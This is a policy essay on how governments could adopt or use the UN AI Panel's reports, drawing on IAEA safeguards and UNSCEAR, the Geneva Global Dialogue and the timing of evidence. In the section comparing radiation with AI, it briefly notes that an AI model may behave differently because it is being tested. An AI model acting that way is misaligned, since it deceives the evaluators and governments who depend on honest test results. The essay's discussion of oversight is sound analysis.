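The International Atomic Energy Agency has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. Its inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and they learn industrial secrets in the process. The agency's standard safeguards agreement, from the early 1970s, requires it to protect these secrets. The agency may not publish what it learns or pass it to any country, organisation or person. The main exceptions are its staff and governing board, to the extent that they need the information. The agency may also publish summary figures on nuclear material if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree.

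Each year, the IAEA publishes its conclusions about groups of countries without the underlying inspection data. It adjusts the wording to the access it had. For countries that have accepted only the standard agreement, it may conclude that declared nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. For some that have also accepted wider inspections, it can conclude that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. AI institutes could easily copy this. "We found no dangerous ability in the released version" and "we found none with the safeguards off" should be separate standard phrases, each available only to institutes that had the corresponding access.

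Other parts of the precedent don't apply to the UN Panel. The IAEA has a legal right to inspect, and its inspectors work for an international body, whereas the Panel would receive its evidence from national bodies. Inspectors can also weigh plutonium, and the agency treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough to make a bomb. There is no comparable unit for an AI model's ability to attack a hospital.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

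Many scientists would object to relying on confidential findings. In their view, a report is scientific because sceptics can trace each claim to its evidence and test it. They would argue that if the UN Panel asks readers to accept secret findings, it will end up publishing whatever a few governments want the world to believe.

The objection has some historical support. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons to the UN Security Council. Other countries could not check it, and much of it turned out to be wrong. A month later the head of the IAEA told the council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, and he was right. Outsiders could not examine all of the inspectors' evidence either, but the inspectors had investigated in Iraq themselves and did not work for a government that was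 preparing for war.

Published findings often rest on raw data that readers rarely see. Statistical offices publish unemployment rates based on confidential survey answers, and medical researchers publish results without releasing patients' records. Readers can still study the methods and compare the results with other people's. If the objection rules out all evidence that readers can't inspect, it also rules out unemployment figures, which are generally accepted as scientific.

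Some secret findings can also be checked without revealing the method. If researchers claimed to have a secret attack on encryption, a sceptical cryptographer could encrypt a message and ask them to read it. A correct answer would show that the attack worked without showing how, though the choice of encryption might reveal which kind was weak. Similarly, the UN Panel could commission a simulated hospital network that the institute had never seen. The institute would run the model on it while outside observers recorded only whether the model succeeded. The Panel would not need access to the model, but it would need money and a broader mandate.

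Attested findings can also become easier to check over time. In tests that covered models up to February 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a university could often test a similar ability in an open model before the Panel's next annual report. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match more recent jumps in ability. Where they do, independent researchers could soon check an attested finding, which would give institutes a reason not to exaggerate.

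The objection does justify strict limits. The Panel's main conclusions should rest on evidence that anyone can read, and no conclusion should depend on an attestation alone. The Panel could put attested findings in a separate box, listing the institutes, what each had examined and stood to gain, and in general terms what they withheld. Each entry would expire after a year unless someone had published the evidence or an independent team had confirmed the finding. The resolution might allow this without amendment if the institutes first published their attestations with a description of their methods, because the Panel would then be citing an existing document. Before any institute sent an attestation, the members would have to decide whether two paragraphs with three signatures count as "existing research".

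## What would count as global adoption of the report?

Suppose the UN Panel's members agree to accept signed attestations from institutes and include one in their 2027 report. Governments could ignore the report, thank the Panel, agree with the findings or rewrite a law because of them. Diplomats and campaigners use "adoption" for several of these responses, so two people who both want the world to adopt a report may want very different things.

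A General Assembly resolution that welcomes the report, with support from every region, is probably the most the Panel can hope for in 2027. That would be worth having, but it wouldn't show that any ministry had used the report.

### Five meanings of adoption

| Response | What a government commits itself to | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Taking note | Acknowledging that the report exists | Reject every finding |
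| Welcoming | Supporting the report's publication in general terms | Dispute particular findings |
| Endorsing | Standing behind the findings politically | Do nothing about them |
| Approving the text | The exact wording its delegates agreed | Do nothing, though disputing the facts would be awkward |
| Using it in law or policy | Whatever the law or policy requires | Change the law later |

In decision 55/488, from 2001, the General Assembly defined the weakest phrase, "takes note of", as a neutral term that expresses neither approval nor disapproval. "Welcomes" and "endorses" have looser, mostly political meanings, but governments still argue over them. After the 2018 dispute over whether to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, the climate summit settled for welcoming its "timely completion", which avoided the question of whether its findings were right.

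"Adoption" below means one of the four formal steps, and "use" means that a law, policy or official decision draws on the findings. General Assembly resolutions on subjects like this are recommendations, so the findings become binding only when a law uses them. A government can use a report it never adopted. Chinese AI law, for example, contains the Safety Report's risk categories, although no UN body has endorsed that report.

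Publication by the UN doesn't count as either. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the United Nations or the official position of any government.

### How governments adopt radiation science

The findings of UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, have been taken up around the world even though governments don't approve its text. The General Assembly created the committee in December 1955, when many people feared fallout from nuclear weapons tests. The Assembly decides which countries belong, and each member government appoints a scientist to represent it, along with alternates and advisers. UNSCEAR's scientists therefore have closer ties to governments than the UN Panel's members, who serve in a personal capacity.

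Under the original mandate, governments send the committee their radiation measurements and relevant research results. Its secretariat in Vienna now also runs worldwide surveys of how much radiation patients, workers and the general public receive, and asks governments to name a contact person who can supply national figures. Staff and consultants draft the evaluations, and national delegations discuss them at yearly sessions. The scientists agree on the report among themselves, without the line-by-line review that diplomats give an IPCC summary.

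In the autumn, diplomats adopt a resolution on the scientific committee's work. According to the UN General Assembly, its Fourth Committee adopted the 2019 draft without a vote, after hearing that it would not affect the UN's programme budget. The full Assembly adopted the next resolution on 10 December 2020 (UN General Assembly, *Effects of atomic radiation*, 2020). Governments can support such a resolution without checking every dose estimate, because it mainly praises the scientific committee and asks it to continue its work. In the October 2025 debate, the European Union commended the committee (EEAS, *EU Statement*, 2025), and the Holy See Mission (2025) cited the committee's findings on medical exposure.

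Putting a report's findings to use takes longer and involves other organisations. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a non-governmental group of experts, draws on UNSCEAR's evaluations when it recommends dose limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency and several partners, including the World Health Organization, take account of both bodies' work in their *Basic Safety Standards*. The 2014 edition limits the public's dose from regulated activities to one millisievert a year in normal circumstances. Governments then put such limits into national law, and EU countries must do so under a 2013 directive.

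UNSCEAR never had to recommend a limit itself, which is encouraging for a UN Panel that may not recommend anything. But other bodies would have to turn the Panel's findings into standards, and the Network's guidance on testing could become part of those standards. If the Panel reported that evaluators were missing a dangerous ability, the institutes could write a better test, and regulators could then require developers to pass it.

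### Why radiation is an easier subject

AI evaluators have no unit like the millisievert, which means the same thing in every country. When three institutes gave one model the same mathematics questions, they at first got three different scores. Unlike uranium, an AI model may also behave differently because it is being tested.

Radiation scientists can also work slowly with little harm, because the physics stays the same. UNSCEAR's report to the General Assembly shows that preparing its scientific reports for 2024 spanned six sessions, from the 66th to the 71st. The first volume came out in December 2025, according to the publication page for UNSCEAR's *Deliberations of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2025). An AI report that took this long would describe models that hardly anyone still used.

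Competing companies own the most valuable evidence about frontier models, whereas much of the evidence on radiation comes from hospitals, regulators and public laboratories, whose governments have promised to share it.

UNSCEAR's politics were difficult at the start. The United States and the Soviet Union, whose bomb tests caused most of the fallout, were both among its first 15 members. The committee's early reports helped make the scientific case for the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, so rival powers can accept a common account of a danger they are creating. But both governments took part in UNSCEAR from the beginning, whereas the United States voted against the UN Panel's membership.

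### What governments agreed in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. Other counts range from 2,200, in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), to more than 4,200, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

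The UN Panel's presentation took up one hour of a programme of almost 15 hours, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says participants then discussed the Panel's findings in four sessions on AI's opportunities, the gap between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary rather than having governments negotiate a text. The co-chairs released it on 8 September, two months after the meeting. The summary commits nobody, because it is their account of what they heard. Joris de Mooij describes it in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

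The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of AI's development and use.
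- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work together.

None of the four mentions the UN Panel's report, independent testing or loss of control, the areas where institute research would help most.

The Panel may still have influenced the summary. The Panel argued in its report that the AI divide is about the capacity to shape the technology, not just access to it, and the co-chairs draw much the same distinction. But developing countries were asking for capacity-building before the Panel existed, so the similar wording is weak evidence that the co-chairs used the report.

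"Convergence" may also overstate the agreement. The co-chairs list human rights among the points of convergence, yet EJIL: Talk! found no reference to them in the statements by the G77 and China, Türkiye or Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly asked for AI grounded in human rights law. The recurring theme was universal access to the technology. The co-chairs acknowledged that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as de Mooij notes in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

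In the written comments before the meeting, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Only governments vote in the General Assembly, so a report that focused on frontier risks and offered nothing on capacity-building would probably get little from them beyond a polite reception.

The Panel can address this without leaving out frontier risks. If it reported that an AI model could shut down a hospital's network, it could add evidence on which precautions, such as offline backups and paper procedures, work in countries without an institute. A health ministry could then act on a finding that would otherwise seem to concern only the British and American governments.

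Diplomats at a February 2026 discussion, recorded in the UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), hoped the Dialogue's first meeting would build shared understanding and trust rather than produce final answers. But they also thought the Dialogue's credibility depended on concrete outcomes, even small ones. A statement about the Panel's next report that governments agreed on would be a small, concrete outcome.

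### Where governments could adopt the 2027 report

A General Assembly resolution is the most obvious route to global adoption, and the yearly resolution on radiation could serve as a template. Every country has one vote. A resolution that "welcomes" the report will attract fewer supporters than one that "takes note of" it. The Assembly could perhaps take note of the report without a vote, but a recorded vote on welcoming it would be more informative, even if some countries opposed it, because each government would have to take a position.

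It's harder to say how many votes would make the result global. The 117 countries that voted for the Panel's members make up 61% of the UN's membership, but they don't include the United States. A reasonable standard would be a majority of countries in each of the UN's five regional groups. The leading AI countries' positions would be reported separately, because a vote count alone can't show whether the countries best able to reduce the risk are in favour.

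The second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, could produce "common understandings" among governments about priorities for AI governance, which the first did not. The new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments and seek agreement on these understandings, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Governments could include a sentence recognising the Panel's reports as a shared scientific basis for discussion, which would come close to endorsing the Panel without endorsing each finding.

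But common understandings need agreement, and de Mooij points out that including every country makes the process legitimate but agreement harder. The Dialogue's next meeting may also be the last chance to reach them. Participants in the Brookings discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, although the Panel's mandate runs for three years. Some governments might therefore praise the report to help the Panel continue, and others might withhold support to gain leverage in negotiations, so it would be hard to tell from either response what they thought of the science.

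Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. The summits produced the Safety Report and the main developers attend them, so a summit declaration could lead companies to use the findings. But fewer countries take part than in the General Assembly, and the most important ones don't always support the declarations. The United States and Britain declined to sign the 2025 Paris declaration.

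Regional bodies might use the report before the whole world adopts it. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a guide to AI governance that year. Either could build the Panel's findings into the next revision of its document without agreement from the United States or China. The EU could use them in its guidance to regulators. According to Tanner and colleagues, the EU's representative told the Geneva meeting that the world needed a credible, independent scientific baseline.

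The Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). It could ask the Panel's co-chairs to brief it, which would draw a great deal of attention to a finding. But it is a poor place to seek adoption, because it has only 15 members and any of the five permanent ones can veto a resolution.

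### Translation, briefings and money

Governments cannot meaningfully adopt a report unless their officials can read it. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its three-page executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full report only in English and French.

The summary omits the full report's finding that government experts mostly see the data developers choose to share. An official who reads only Spanish, Arabic, Chinese or Russian would learn from the summary that evaluation methods are underdeveloped, but not that developers control much of the evidence. The main text is short, so translating it into those four languages shouldn't be expensive. UNSCEAR's reports have reached a wider public through a plain-language booklet by the UN Environment Programme, which is available in 16 languages, according to UNIS Vienna.

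Translating the report isn't enough in countries where nobody has the job of reading it. According to UN figures cited by the Panel, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. An ambassador in New York could vote to welcome the report even if no one at home had read it. Participants in the UN Foundation's discussion stressed outreach beyond experts and asked for hybrid meetings that officials could join from their capitals.

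Regional briefings would be a good use of the few weeks between the report and the Dialogue. A Panel member could present the findings to, say, West African regulators, and someone from an institute could explain what the tests involved. Officials could ask about phone scams in Hausa as well as attacks on simulated networks. The Panel would also learn from their questions which parts of its report people had misunderstood.

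All this costs money, which political support doesn't guarantee. In a 2024 debate reported by the United Nations, Canada's representative, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said UNSCEAR still had consensus support in an increasingly divided world. At the same meeting, another speaker voiced concern that the committee's share of the regular budget had shrunk and called voluntary funding unpredictable and unsustainable. The UN Panel already relies on voluntary funding. Governments that want to show they value its report would do so more convincingly by paying for translation and briefings from the regular budget than by endorsing it with a stronger verb.

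### From an institute's finding to a resolution

The British institute's Zero Energy result, published on 1 December 2026, might take about a year to be adopted. This estimate assumes that the UN Panel stops accepting new evidence at the end of February and publishes its report in mid-April, which would give delegations over two weeks to read it, compared with five days in 2026. It also assumes that the co-chairs again need about two months for their summary and that the General Assembly acts in early December, as it did on radiation in 2020.

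The last column of the table shows how much the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow in the meantime if it doubled every four to seven months, the rate the Panel cites.

| Date | Step | Months since publication | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | The institute publishes its result | 0 | None |
| End of February 2027 | The Panel stops accepting evidence | 3 | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
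| Mid-April 2027 | The Panel publishes its report | 4.5 | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Governments discuss it in New York | 5 | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| Early July 2027 | The co-chairs publish their summary | 7 | 2.0 to 3.4 times |
| September 2027 | Governments review the Global Digital Compact | 10 | 2.7 to 5.7 times |
| Early December 2027 | The General Assembly adopts a resolution | 12 | 3.3 to 8.0 times |

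This is a favourable example, because the institute had already published its finding. If it had given a developer 90 days from 1 December to fix a problem, it could not have published until 1 March, just after the Panel's cut-off. The finding would have had to wait for the 2028 report, by which time there might be no Dialogue to present it to. The Panel could avoid this delay by accepting urgent evidence late, with a note that reviewers had less time to check it.

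Governments could also move faster. The Assembly doesn't have to wait for December; it adopted resolution 79/325 in August, for example. Diplomats could draft a short resolution in April and adopt it in June, especially if it welcomed the Panel's work in general without mentioning individual findings. That would cut the total from twelve months to about six or seven.

### What had changed by November 2026

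One figure in the July report is already out of date. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose AI models. The Panel reported that the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, based on data up to about May 2026. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, using tools.

The second increase is 29.2 percentage points in about six months, or nearly 5 points a month, compared with 2.3 points a month over the earlier period. The test conditions may differ, so this does not establish that progress doubled in speed. Part of the gain may come from tools, because a model that can run code or search the web has an advantage over one that answers from memory, and a search might turn up discussion of the questions.

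Still, governments would have got a badly outdated picture of what the best available AI system could do from the July report. If the General Assembly had adopted a resolution welcoming the report in early December, its headline score would have been almost 30 points too low.

A high exam score doesn't make a model dangerous, and much of the report stays accurate for longer than such scores do. Developers still design most safety tests, most countries still can't assess a frontier model, and most of the computing power is still in the United States. Governments can reasonably welcome or endorse findings like these a year after the Panel wrote them, but they shouldn't do the same with a year-old list of what models can and can't do. The Panel could help by putting lasting findings in the main text and dated measurements in an annex that it updates online.

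### Whether thematic briefs could close the gap

About two months passed between the end of the OpenAI incident and the UN Panel's September brief. At the same doubling time, task length would have grown by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 in that period. Briefs can therefore keep up with AI much better than an annual report can, at least when the evidence is public.

The Panel's plans don't make full use of this. Tanner and colleagues list the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as topics for briefs before the next report. These topics are worthwhile, and governments seem to agree on child safety. But none of them gives the institutes a regular place to report what new frontier models can do.

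The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a more regular reporting system while governments were still negotiating the Panel's terms. Working groups would publish reports twice a year, plus special ones on urgent topics, first as drafts and later in final form. The annual report would build on these and come out in time for the Dialogue. Under this system, the Panel could have updated its exam scores in the autumn and noted the change in test conditions.

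More briefs would strain a panel of part-time experts with a small secretariat, and a rushed brief could damage the Panel's reputation. A short brief every three months on frontier capabilities seems manageable if institutes supply their published results in a common format. The Panel would still have to explain how much confidence each result deserved, which takes longer than copying a score.

Governments couldn't formally adopt each brief, because negotiating its adoption would take longer than writing it, but they may not need to. The Security Council held its meeting on frontier AI two days after the September brief came out. France had wider reasons for calling the meeting, so it can't be credited to the brief, but ministers had a current UN account of the incident to read beforehand without any government having to welcome it first.

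In the yearly resolution welcoming the annual report, the Assembly could ask each government to name an official in advance to receive every brief, much as governments name contacts for UNSCEAR's surveys. Six months after sending a brief, the Panel's secretariat could ask those officials what they had done with it. A reply such as "we changed how hospitals store their backups" would be better evidence of use than the voting record.
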